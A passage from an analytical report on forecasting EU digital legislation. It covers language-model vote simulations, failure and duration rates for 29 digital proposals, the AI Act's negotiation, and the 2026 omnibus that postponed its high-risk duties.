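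### Forecasts by language models

Researchers have begun to use language models for some of this work. *Legislative decision-making and changes in policy design in the European Union*, a 2025 conference paper, trains BERT, a small language model, to find the actors that a legal text involves. It applies the model to more than 3,000 texts from over 1,000 procedures and compares the Commission's proposals with the final laws. This method could detect changes that barely affect edit distance, such as replacing a national authority with an EU agency throughout a law.

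*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models played members of Parliament and predicted how the seven political groups would vote. Its results for four digital laws can be compared with the crude guess that every group would vote in favour.

| Law | Groups predicted correctly | Correct if all seven voted in favour |
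|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| European Digital Identity | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| European Health Data Space | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Data on short-term rentals | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Total | 24 of 28 | 19 of 28 |

The simulation was more accurate than the crude guess overall, but not on the AI Act, where it wrongly predicted that the far-right Identity and Democracy group would vote against. Four laws are too few to measure its accuracy well. Such predictions can help forecast the size of a majority, but they add little to a forecast of whether a law will pass, because the plenary rarely rejects one. The simulated votes were also on finished texts, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models could have predicted the amendments.

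Anyone who repeats the exercise on past laws, or asks a model which parts of an old proposal survived, should use a model whose training data end before the vote. Otherwise, it may reproduce the result from news reports. Pending files avoid this problem. A forecaster can record a model's predictions for each disputed article when the Commission publishes a proposal, and later compare their accuracy with that of always predicting that the Commission's text survives.

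## What happened to EU digital proposals

The EU-wide rates cover everything the EU regulates, including fisheries and farm payments, so a forecast about AI rules also needs a narrower reference class of proposals about software, data and online services. About thirty such proposals are old enough to be useful. That is too few for precise rates, but enough to check whether digital proposals fail more often or take longer than others.

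### Which files count

Two Brussels think tanks have published lists of EU digital legislation that look like a ready-made reference class. Bruegel's *A dataset on EU legislation for the digital world* (2024) runs to the end of the 2019–2024 term. *A dataset of EU legal and policy instruments for the digital world* (Zenner, Marcus and Sekut, 2025) updates it for the Centre for European Policy Studies. Both sort entries into 12 areas, from cybersecurity to finance, and mark each as enacted, in progress or planned.

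Neither list has a category for failed proposals. The July 2025 edition includes the 2002 ePrivacy Directive but omits the regulation meant to replace it. It also omits the AI Liability Directive and the regulation on standard essential patents. The Commission approved the withdrawal of all three proposals that month. Because of this survivorship bias, a forecaster who counted the outcomes in this list would find a failure rate of zero.

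The lists also cover more than a forecaster of AI rules needs. Zenner and colleagues include laws on critical raw materials, foreign subsidies and late payment of invoices, but leave out omnibus proposals because these create no new laws.

The set below takes candidates from the lists, adds the withdrawn files and applies a stricter rule. A file counts if:

- the Commission proposed it between January 2012 and December 2023 under the ordinary legislative procedure;
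- it would place binding duties or liability on companies because of the software, data or online services they supply or use;
- it creates a law or substantially revises one, which excludes temporary measures and technical consolidations;
- it does not mainly concern telecoms networks or financial services, which have their own older bodies of regulation.

The period covered starts with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and ends early enough that every proposal has had about three years to finish. Some laws are borderline cases. Those on machinery, general product safety and accessibility for disabled people contain digital duties but are excluded because they mainly cover other things. The revised Product Liability Directive is included because extending liability to software was one of its main aims.

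### Twenty-nine files

Months are counted from the proposal date to the day the co-legislators signed the law, or to 16 July 2025 for the withdrawn files. The ratings of change are judgements. "Light" means that the co-legislators kept the main parts of the proposal and changed details, "moderate" that they added, dropped or rewrote important duties, and "heavy" that they reversed a central choice or added a major new set of rules. The table names one change for each law so that readers can check the rating.

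| File | Proposed | Ended | Months | Change from the proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Jan 2012 | Apr 2016 | 51 | Heavy: a board of national regulators settles their disputes, without the Commission | Law |
| Electronic identification (eIDAS) | Jun 2012 | Jul 2014 | 26 | Moderate: three security levels for electronic IDs | Law |
| Network security (NIS) | Feb 2013 | Jul 2016 | 41 | Moderate: lighter duties for online services | Law |
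| Portability of online content | Dec 2015 | Jun 2017 | 18 | Light: free services may choose whether to take part | Law |
| Digital content contracts | Dec 2015 | May 2019 | 41 | Moderate: time limit on the supplier's burden of proof | Law |
| Geo-blocking | May 2016 | Feb 2018 | 21 | Light: same three bans | Law |
| Audiovisual media | May 2016 | Nov 2018 | 30 | Moderate: quota for European works up from 20% to 30% | Law |
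| Copyright | Sep 2016 | Apr 2019 | 31 | Heavy: platforms' liability for uploads rewritten | Law |
| ePrivacy Regulation | Jan 2017 | Jul 2025 | 102 | – | Withdrawn |
| Electronic evidence | Apr 2018 | Jul 2023 | 63 | Heavy: the provider's country can refuse some orders | Law |
| Platforms and business users | Apr 2018 | Jun 2019 | 14 | Moderate: 30 days' notice before closing an account | Law |
| Terrorist content online | Sep 2018 | Apr 2021 | 32 | Moderate: no duty to use automated filters | Law |
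| Data Governance Act | Nov 2020 | May 2022 | 18 | Light: same main schemes | Law |
| Digital Services Act | Dec 2020 | Oct 2022 | 22 | Moderate: ban on advertising targeted at children | Law |
| Digital Markets Act | Dec 2020 | Sep 2022 | 21 | Moderate: large messaging services must open to rivals | Law |
| Network security (NIS 2) | Dec 2020 | Dec 2022 | 24 | Light: extra incident report within 72 hours | Law |
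| AI Act | Apr 2021 | Jun 2024 | 38 | Heavy: chapter on general-purpose models | Law |
| European Digital Identity | Jun 2021 | Apr 2024 | 34 | Moderate: open-source code for digital wallets | Law |
| Political advertising | Nov 2021 | Mar 2024 | 28 | Moderate: ban on non-EU sponsors before elections | Law |
| Platform work | Dec 2021 | Oct 2024 | 34 | Heavy: EU-wide test of employment status dropped | Law |
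| Data Act | Feb 2022 | Dec 2023 | 22 | Moderate: companies may sometimes withhold trade secrets | Law |
| European Health Data Space | May 2022 | Feb 2025 | 33 | Moderate: patients can opt out | Law |
| Child sexual abuse regulation | May 2022 | – | 55 so far | – | Pending |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Sep 2022 | Oct 2024 | 25 | Moderate: lighter regime for open-source organisations | Law |
| Media Freedom Act | Sep 2022 | Apr 2024 | 19 | Moderate: 24 hours' notice before platforms remove media content | Law |
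| Revised Product Liability Directive | Sep 2022 | Oct 2024 | 25 | Light: longer time limit for hidden injuries | Law |
| AI Liability Directive | Sep 2022 | Jul 2025 | 34 | – | Withdrawn |
| Data on short-term rentals | Nov 2022 | Apr 2024 | 17 | Light: same registration scheme | Law |
| Standard essential patents | Apr 2023 | Jul 2025 | 27 | – | Withdrawn |
| *Not counted:* software patents directive | Feb 2002 | Jul 2005 | 41 | – | Rejected |
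| *Not counted:* digital services tax | Mar 2018 | Mar 2019 | 12 | – | Abandoned by ministers |

The last two files don't fit the rule, because the Commission proposed the software patents directive ten years too early and the tax needed unanimity in the Council.

### Rates and times

Of the 29 files, 25 (86%) became law, the Commission withdrew three, and one is pending. Parliament voted none of them down. The three withdrawals are 10.7% of the 28 closed files. The EU-wide rate for 2019–2024 was 9.4%, or 12.6% excluding files that passed without a trilogue. The 12.6% is the fairer comparison because all 25 digital laws went through trilogues. On this evidence, digital proposals fail about as often as other contested proposals.

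With three failures in 28 files, the underlying failure rate is very uncertain. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 28%.

Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the three failures as independent when they all came from a single Commission decision. On 10 February 2025, the day before the Commission announced its list, all 24 closed files in the set had become law. A forecaster who looked only at closed files that day would have put the chance of failure close to zero and missed the warning signs in the files that were still open.

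The 25 adopted laws took a median of 26 months, with a 95% range of 22 to 33, and an average of 29 months. The 12 that the co-legislators signed during the 2019–2024 term averaged 28 months, four months longer than the EU-wide average for non-urgent files. One slow file, on electronic evidence, accounts for most of that gap.

Those times leave out the files that didn't pass. When they are included, it took 30 months for half of the 29 proposals to become law:

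| Age | Law | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| 36 months | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| 48 months | 23 | 2 | 4 |

Of the seven files still open after three years, five later became law. Being late is therefore a weaker sign of failure than the withdrawal studies might suggest, at least up to the fourth year.

More heavily amended laws took longer. The median was about 20 months for the six lightly changed laws, 27 for the 14 moderately changed ones and 38 for the five heavily changed ones. Some of this difference may come from the ratings, since it is easier to remember big changes to a law that took years. The seven directives took a median of 31 months and the 18 regulations about 24. The larger studies also found that directives took longer.

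### Files still open in December 2026

The only proposal in the set still pending is the regulation on child sexual abuse material. The Commission's text would have let authorities order messaging services to scan private messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, so its critics call it "Chat Control". The Council did not agree on a position until November 2025. EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, reported that the Council had dropped the mandatory scanning orders.

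The negotiators now mainly disagree about voluntary scanning, which a temporary law allows on unencrypted services. Parliament blocked an extension as the law expired in spring 2026, according to *European Digital Compliance*, a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Parliament and the Council restored the law in July (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

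According to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have provisionally taken encrypted content out of the permanent regulation. In late November they had still not settled whether providers may scan for grooming and previously unidentified material, or whether a judge must approve the scanning. They planned a trilogue for 8 December. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, wrote on 2 December that they were supposed to finish at that meeting but disagreed on important points. A missed date would probably not end the proposal, since the temporary law runs until April 2028. If the regulation passes, it will count as heavily changed, because its central duty is gone.

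Two slow-moving financial proposals, both from 28 June 2023, fall outside the rule. One would establish a digital euro. Ma and Zhang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *欧盟委员会公布2027年工作计划*, that the Commission plans to advance negotiations on it in 2027. The other would give customers more control over who can use their financial data. Governments were still working on it in April 2026, according to the *EU Policy Update* (2026) from CENTR, the association of Europe's national domain registries.

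Newer proposals are too recent to help estimate a failure rate. The Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package that would simplify data and privacy rules, was still with Parliament's committees in June 2026, according to CENTR. The Digital Networks Act and a revision of the Cybersecurity Act were both proposed in early 2026. Counting these proposals as survivors would lower the failure rate even though their outcomes are not yet known.

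### How the AI Act changed

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the co-legislators signed it on 13 June 2024, according to EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206* (2021). The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It required some other systems, such as chatbots, to disclose that they were AI. It set no specific duties for models that can serve many purposes.

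Parliament put its internal market and civil liberties committees in joint charge of the AI Act, with a rapporteur from each, according to its briefing *Artificial intelligence act*. Five other committees adopted opinions. The rapporteurs published a draft in April 2022, and members tabled more than 3,000 amendments to it, according to a page on a European Commission platform.

The Council agreed its general approach on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council's text would have applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to work out how in a later act. Parliament's text of June 2023 went further. It would have required developers of "foundation models" to assess and reduce risks and to register their models. Developers of generative systems would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material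 they had trained on.

Trilogues followed in June, July, September and October, and European Parliament (2023) noted that they were continuing. In November, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiations nearly broke down because those three governments represent almost half the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the law.

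Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. They agreed on two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every developer must document its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

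The other major dispute was about police use of live facial recognition in public places. The Commission had proposed a ban with exceptions, Parliament wanted a full ban, and the Council wanted wider exceptions. The deal kept the ban and allowed exceptions for finding victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Police need approval from a court or an independent authority, though in urgent cases they can ask for it afterwards. Parliament won several new bans, including on inferring emotions at work or in schools and on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet.

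European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists the chapter on general-purpose models among the changes that Parliament and the Council made to the proposal. Most of the proposal's risk categories and high-risk duties survived, but a forecaster could not have used it to predict the rules for general-purpose models. By June 2023, Parliament and the Council had each adopted a text that regulated these models, so a forecaster could expect some rules, but neither text contained the final law's computing threshold. The case fits Laloux and Delreux's finding that most of a negotiated law's words appear before the trilogues, but it also shows that the words added later can matter a lot.

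### The ePrivacy Regulation's eight years

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of phone calls and messages and is the reason websites ask for consent to cookies. In January 2017, the Commission proposed a regulation to replace it. The Commission wanted the new rules to cover internet services such as WhatsApp and Skype as well as telephone companies, and to apply from 25 May 2018, the same day as the GDPR.

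Parliament took just over nine months to approve a negotiating mandate on the proposed ePrivacy Regulation, voting 318 to 280 in October 2017. Governments in the Council disagreed about cookies, about when companies could use data on who contacted whom without consent, and about whether states could require operators to store such data for the police. In November 2019 the ambassadors rejected a compromise from the Finnish presidency. The Council agreed its mandate in February 2021, under the Portuguese presidency, 49 months after the proposal. Trilogues started that May.

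By then the EU's 2018 telecoms code had removed some of the pressure to pass the regulation. The code widened the definition of a communications service, which brought messaging apps under the old directive from December 2020. This change also made voluntary scanning for child abuse images legally doubtful, so the EU passed the temporary scanning law in 2021. The code had already achieved the regulation's main purpose, and each institution found the old directive easier to accept than the other side's text.

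Trilogues on the ePrivacy Regulation produced no deal before the 2024 election. Parliament chose to resume the file that November, but in February 2025 the Commission listed it for withdrawal because it foresaw no agreement and considered the text out of date. Under the simple model from Reh and colleagues, a file in its ninth year would have had a 71% chance of being listed for withdrawal in a new Commission's first programme. The cookie provisions have since returned in the Digital Omnibus, which keeps consent as the main condition for access to data on a user's device, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

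### The patents regulation

Owners of standard essential patents, such as those on 5G, usually promise to license them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, but they and manufacturers often go to court over what is fair. In April 2023 the Commission proposed requiring owners to register their patents with the EU's intellectual property office. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, the office would have checked whether the patents were truly essential. It would also have helped to determine fair terms.

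Manufacturers that pay for licences, such as carmakers, mostly supported the plan. Large patent owners such as Nokia and Ericsson opposed it. One American industry group told IPWatchdog that the plan would have let large companies set royalty rates collectively.

Parliament adopted its position on the patents proposal in February 2024 by 454 votes to 83, ten months after the Commission proposed it. The Council never adopted a position. A year after Parliament's vote, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, and it confirmed the decision that summer despite objections from some members of Parliament and some governments. Kroet reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that the decision surprised many because the patents proposal was further along than the AI Liability Directive.

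The Commission gave inconsistent explanations. Stéphane Séjourné, the commissioner for industry, told Parliament in April 2025 that the aim was broader agreement. The Commission later said that neither Parliament nor the Council had given "a clear signal of support", which is hard to reconcile with Parliament's majority of more than five to one. The Commission may have meant that the Parliament elected in June 2024 had not repeated the vote.

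Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in Parliament, suspected US pressure because the withdrawal followed a meeting in Paris between the Commission's president and the American vice-president. The Commission delayed answering his requests for documents, and he sued for access. The delay is weak evidence of US pressure, which remains unproven.

The case shows that a vote in Parliament is limited evidence for a forecaster. The ePrivacy Regulation also had Parliament's backing. In both cases Parliament voted early and the Council was the obstacle, so forecasters should give more weight to the Council's general approach than to a large majority in the plenary.

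### What the failures share

Every failure in the set was still without a provisional deal at a European election. A European election can divide the files into those that already had a deal by polling day and those that didn't:

| Election | Open files without a deal | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | GDPR, NIS | Both became law in 2016 |
| 2019 | ePrivacy, electronic evidence, terrorist content | Two became law in 2021 and 2023; ePrivacy stayed open |
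| 2024 | ePrivacy, AI liability, patents, child sexual abuse | The Commission withdrew three; one is pending |

Eight files in the set went through at least one election without a deal. Four of them became law, the Commission withdrew three, and one is still open. The other 21 had become law or had a deal by the first election after their proposal, and all 21 passed. Some of this difference is automatic, because files that finish quickly never face a change of Commission. The difference is still useful for forecasting, because a file's group is known on election day.

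The Commissions that took office in 2014 and 2019 let all of these files continue, while the one that took office in December 2024 withdrew three out of four within eight months. With so few files, the difference could be chance, but the timing fits that Commission's promise to cut regulation.

Slow progress in the Council is another common feature. The Council never agreed a general approach on the patents regulation or the AI Liability Directive, and it took four years to agree one on ePrivacy. But it also took 41 months to agree its position on the GDPR, which became law ten months later. The lack of a general approach is therefore a warning that a file may fail, while reaching one is a good sign, even very late.

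Each of the three failed proposals also had a fallback that enough governments could accept. Without ePrivacy, the 2002 directive stayed in force. Without the patents regulation, courts went on deciding what licences should cost, and without the AI Liability Directive, national liability law continued to apply. The two proposals that survived the 2019 election gave police and prosecutors new powers over online content and data. Interior ministers wanted these powers and could not easily have made them work across borders without an EU law. The GDPR complicates this explanation, because it passed even though the 1995 data protection directive would have stayed in force without it.

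The three failed proposals have less in common on the other predictors. They were between 27 and 102 months old when they failed, two were regulations and one was a directive, and their subjects ranged from cookies to patents. They faced intense industry opposition, but so did the Digital Markets Act, which passed in 21 months.

### How the rate moves with the rule

The rate of 11% comes from one way of drawing the boundary. Other reasonable rules give different answers:

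| Rule | Failed, of closed files | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | 3 of 28 | 11% |
| With the three borderline laws (machinery, product safety, accessibility) | 3 of 31 | 10% |
| With eight telecoms and finance laws from the lists | 3 of 36 | 8% |
| With those eight and the late payment regulation, if the Commission withdraws it | 4 of 37 | 11% |
| Main rule, if the child sexual abuse regulation fails | 4 of 29 | 14% |
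| Proposals from 2017 onwards only | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| With the software patents directive and the digital services tax | 5 of 30 | 17% |
| Proposals from 2022 and 2023 only | 2 of 8 | 25% |

The eight telecoms and finance laws are those on the open internet, the telecoms code, roaming, gigabit networks, payment services, crypto-assets, digital resilience in finance and trading on distributed ledgers. All eight passed, so including them lowers the failure rate slightly, but a contested AI proposal resembles the main set more closely. Classification can also affect the count. Zenner and colleagues list the late payment regulation under finance, in the same column as the digital euro. If the Commission completes the withdrawal it proposed in November 2026, a count based on their list will include the regulation as a failed digital proposal, although it concerns unpaid invoices.

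Adding the two famous failures, the software patents directive and the tax proposal, without the successes from the same years inflates the failure rate. Parliament rejected the software patents directive by 648 votes to 14 at second reading in 2005, and people who work on digital policy still remember it. They are less likely to remember ordinary successes, such as the 2005 proposal to make telecoms companies store call data, which became law in six months. A sound extension back to 2002 would include every digital proposal of that decade. The tax proposal belongs with other tax proposals.

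Counting only prominent laws can inflate the passage rate. Bruegel named the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, the Data Act and the AI Act as the most important digital files of the 2019–2024 term, and all four passed. Bruegel first published this list in July 2023, when two of the four were already law.

The rates for recent proposals are the most relevant to a forecast, but they are also the least reliable. Two of the eight closed files failed, which gives a failure rate of 25% with a 95% range of 3% to 65%. The window also ends just before the 2024 election, so it includes several files that a new Commission was about to review and none that it had proposed. The main rule's 11% is a steadier starting point for most files. For a file that goes through an election without a deal, the record of the eight files that did so is a better one.

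## Changes to digital laws after adoption, including the AI Act

Parliament and the Council have replaced or overhauled at least three of the 25 digital laws in the reference class since adopting them. They replaced the 2016 network security directive after six years, rewrote much of the electronic identification regulation after ten, and amended the AI Act after 25 months. A pending proposal would change at least four more: the GDPR, the Data Act, the Data Governance Act and the regulation on platforms and business users. A forecast of when a duty will bind companies therefore has to allow for the date to change after adoption.

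### The AI omnibus, step by step

Companies can most easily show that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Many governments were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the rules.

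The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). An omnibus is a single proposal that amends several existing laws. Parliament and the Council had eight and a half months to agree on it before the duties were due to apply.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission publishes the proposal |
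| 13 March 2026 | Council agrees its general approach |
| 18 March | Parliament's two lead committees adopt their report, 101 to 9 with 8 abstentions |
| 26 March | Plenary adopts its negotiating position, 569 to 45 with 23 abstentions |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a provisional deal |
| 2 June | Committees approve the deal, 93 to 4 with 15 abstentions |
| 16 June | Plenary adopts the law, 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions |
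| 29 June | Council gives final approval |
| 8 July | Parliament and Council sign Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| 24 July | Publication in the Official Journal |
| 27 July | Entry into force |

The law took effect six days before the old deadline. Trilogues lasted six weeks, compared with six months for the AI Act itself, but still overran. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over AI in products that EU safety laws already cover delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

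Parliament's March position, described in *Artificial intelligence act*, won 89% of the votes cast. The final text won 65%, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Nearly all of the lost support went to abstentions, which don't count against a text at first reading, so the drop didn't threaten the law's adoption.

### The AI Act's current timetable

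The dates below come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the original Act.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
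| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | – | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test scheme) in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems used alone, in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
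| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems by 16 months and for those built into products by 12. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) that the omnibus did not suspend any duty that already applied.

Official summaries sometimes get details wrong. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the deadline for national sandboxes as 2 December 2027, but the law sets it at 2 August 2027. It also describes the extra time for marking content as three months, when the law allows four. The Official Journal is therefore a more reliable source for forecasting questions about these dates.

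The 16-month delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties amounts to a permanent exemption for some systems first sold during those months. The duties don't cover a system that was on the market before they began to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If a company lawfully sells even one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

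Most of the standards whose lateness caused the delay are still missing. The first, on quality management for AI providers, appeared in October 2026, when the standards bodies were still working on the rest. The new dates don't depend on when the standards are finished.

### How the final text differed from the proposal

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk dates | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support exist, and by 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 at the latest | Those latest dates, with no condition |
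| Registering systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | No longer required | Still required, with less information |
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Duty moves from companies to the Commission and governments | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Using sensitive personal data to find bias | Allowed where necessary | Allowed only where strictly necessary |
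| Extra time to mark AI-generated content | 6 months | 4 months |
| Sexual images | No new ban | Two new bans |
| AI in machinery | Stays directly under the AI Act | Moves to the machinery regulation, which must gain equivalent requirements |
| AI Office's enforcement powers | Left largely to a later Commission act | Written into the law, including inspections and fines |

This is a moderate change by the ratings applied to the 29 digital files. The co-legislators kept the postponement, which was the main purpose, and reversed or softened several of the cuts to other duties. They added the bans after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by producing sexualised images of real people.

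Most of this was visible by the end of March. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, shows that the Council's position and the committees' report both had fixed dates, a simplified registration duty and a ban on non-consensual sexual images. A forecaster who assumed that anything in both texts would survive would have been right on all three. On the grace period for marking content, the Council wanted six months and Parliament wanted three. They settled on four, close to the midpoint of four and a half that an unweighted compromise model would predict.

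The change for machinery was harder to predict. The Council had asked only for guidance on how the AI Act fits with product laws, while the committees wanted lighter rules for AI in products generally. The compromise took out machinery and gave the Commission power to limit overlapping requirements in other sectors through delegated acts, which it must adopt by 2 August 2027. The duties for AI in toys, lifts or medical devices can therefore still change without a new law.

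### Critics and defenders

Defenders of the omnibus argued that companies could not sensibly comply without standards. Niestadt quotes industry groups that called for the delay. One of them, CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that later became law. Two telecoms associations wanted more time, with the duties starting a year after the standards were ready. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE also considered the extension reasonable.

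The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and to the planned cuts to registration and AI literacy requirements. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the proposal "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". After the deal, the European Disability Forum argued in a briefing (EDF, 2026) that the changes weaken human rights protections and put companies' interests first.

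The law has also drawn criticism for changing too little. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes, which she calls "more cosmetic than real", postpone this problem without solving it.

The evidence supports the defenders on the original date. No harmonised standard was available on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to interpret the requirements themselves, in some countries without a working authority to ask. Parliament and the Council agreed with the critics about some of the other cuts, and restored registration and the stricter test for sensitive data. The critics still object to the delay itself, and their objection is stronger than its length alone suggests because products already on the market are exempt.

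The Commission's case for skipping an impact assessment was weak. It said the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing, but industry, the Council and Parliament all preferred a different way of setting the dates, which the co-legislators adopted.

The Commission's estimate of up to €429.5 million a year in savings also needs adjusting. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from removing the AI literacy duty from companies. Companies kept a lighter version of the duty, so that saving no longer holds in full. Another €68–204 million came from the new dates, and those savings last only until the delay ends.

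### Other postponements

The AI omnibus was one of many proposals to postpone a law that companies or regulators were not ready for. The table lists 16 Commission proposals since 2012, all under the ordinary legislative procedure, to give companies more time to meet duties in an adopted law. Months are counted from the proposal to the signing of the resulting law.

| Duties postponed | Proposed | Signed | Months | Old date | New date |
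|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' capital rules (Solvency II) | May 2012 | Sep 2012 | 3.9 | Nov 2012 | Jan 2014 |
| Solvency II, second time | Oct 2013 | Dec 2013 | 2.3 | Jan 2014 | Jan 2016 |
| Switch to euro-wide bank transfers (SEPA) | Jan 2014 | Feb 2014 | 1.6 | 1 Feb 2014 | Aug 2014 |
| Securities trading (MiFID II) | Feb 2016 | Jun 2016 | 4.4 | Jan 2017 | Jan 2018 |
| Information sheets for investment products | Nov 2016 | Dec 2016 | 1.1 | 31 Dec 2016 | Jan 2018 |
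| Selling insurance | Dec 2017 | Mar 2018 | 2.8 | 23 Feb 2018 | Oct 2018 |
| Medical devices | Apr 2020 | Apr 2020 | 0.7 | May 2020 | May 2021 |
| Medical devices, second time (older devices) | Jan 2023 | Mar 2023 | 2.2 | May 2024 | End of 2027 or 2028 |
| Laboratory tests (in vitro diagnostics) | Oct 2021 | Jan 2022 | 3.4 | May 2022 | 2025 to 2027 |
| Laboratory tests, second time | Jan 2024 | Jun 2024 | 4.7 | From May 2025 | End of 2027 to 2029 |
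| Deforestation-free products | Oct 2024 | Dec 2024 | 2.6 | 30 Dec 2024 | 30 Dec 2025 |
| Deforestation, second time | Oct 2025 | Dec 2025 | 1.9 | 30 Dec 2025 | 30 Dec 2026 |
| Sustainability reporting and supply-chain checks | Feb 2025 | Apr 2025 | 1.5 | Reports due 2026; checks from 2027 | Reports due 2028; checks from 2028 |
| Supply-chain checks for batteries | May 2025 | Jul 2025 | 1.9 | Aug 2025 | Aug 2027 |
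| Chemical labelling | Jul 2025 | Nov 2025 | 4.6 | Jul 2026 | Jan 2028 |
| High-risk AI | Nov 2025 | Jul 2026 | 7.6 | Aug 2026 | Dec 2027 |

All 16 proposals became law, and the co-legislators signed 14 of them (88%) before the old date. The other two, on bank transfers and selling insurance, came less than four weeks late and applied retroactively, so companies still got their extra time. The median proposal took about two and a half months, roughly a tenth of the average for an ordinary non-urgent proposal.

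The list is not exhaustive, and failed attempts to postpone a law would be harder to find than successful ones. Even without that bias, 16 successes in 16 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 21%. An approaching deadline does not always produce agreement, because one side may not mind missing it. The temporary law on voluntary scanning for child abuse images lapsed from spring to July 2026, and some members of Parliament were content to let that happen.

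The AI omnibus was the slowest of the 16, mainly because it did more than move dates. The sustainability postponement did little else and passed in under seven weeks, while the Commission put its substantive changes to the same laws in a separate proposal, which took a year. The AI omnibus combined new dates with disputed changes on registration, sensitive data and machinery, and almost ran out of time. A forecaster should check whether a proposal to postpone dates also contains substantive changes.

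Parliament and the Council can also grant more time than the Commission proposes. In October 2025 the Commission proposed keeping the date when the deforestation law would start to apply to large companies, with a six-month grace period on checks. Parliament and the Council instead gave every company another year to comply.

### How often a second postponement follows

The 16 proposals concern 12 sets of duties. Three of these, on batteries, chemical labelling and high-risk AI, have not reached their new dates, so they are censored. Of the other nine, five (56%) were postponed a second time. Four of the five are in the table, and the fifth is companies' duties to check their suppliers, which a February 2026 directive moved from 2028 to 2029.

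All four laws on products and supply chains were postponed twice, but only one of the five financial laws was. Nine cases are too few to prove that the subject matters, but their histories suggest why it might. Banks and trading firms mostly needed time to finish their own computer systems. Medical device makers depended on certification bodies that had too little capacity, and importers of timber, coffee and cocoa depended on a central EU database that the Commission feared would not cope. Delaying the deforestation law by a year did not solve that problem. Insurers covered by Solvency II also depended on others, since the law's first new date arrived before the EU had agreed a companion law they needed.

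In the four cases in the table, the second proposal came 10 to 33 months after the co-legislators signed the first postponement. In the fifth case, on supplier checks, the second postponement came through the separate sustainability proposal, which the Commission had published before the co-legislators signed the first. The second proposal came two to three months before the new date for deforestation and Solvency II, and about 16 months before it for medical devices and laboratory tests. The lack of a new proposal a year before a date is therefore only weak evidence that the date will hold.

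### The omnibus packages

The AI omnibus is part of a wider programme of omnibus packages. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists ten between February 2025 and June 2026, covering sustainability, investment, agriculture, smaller companies, defence, chemicals, digital rules, the environment, cars, and food and feed safety. The total has since reached 12.

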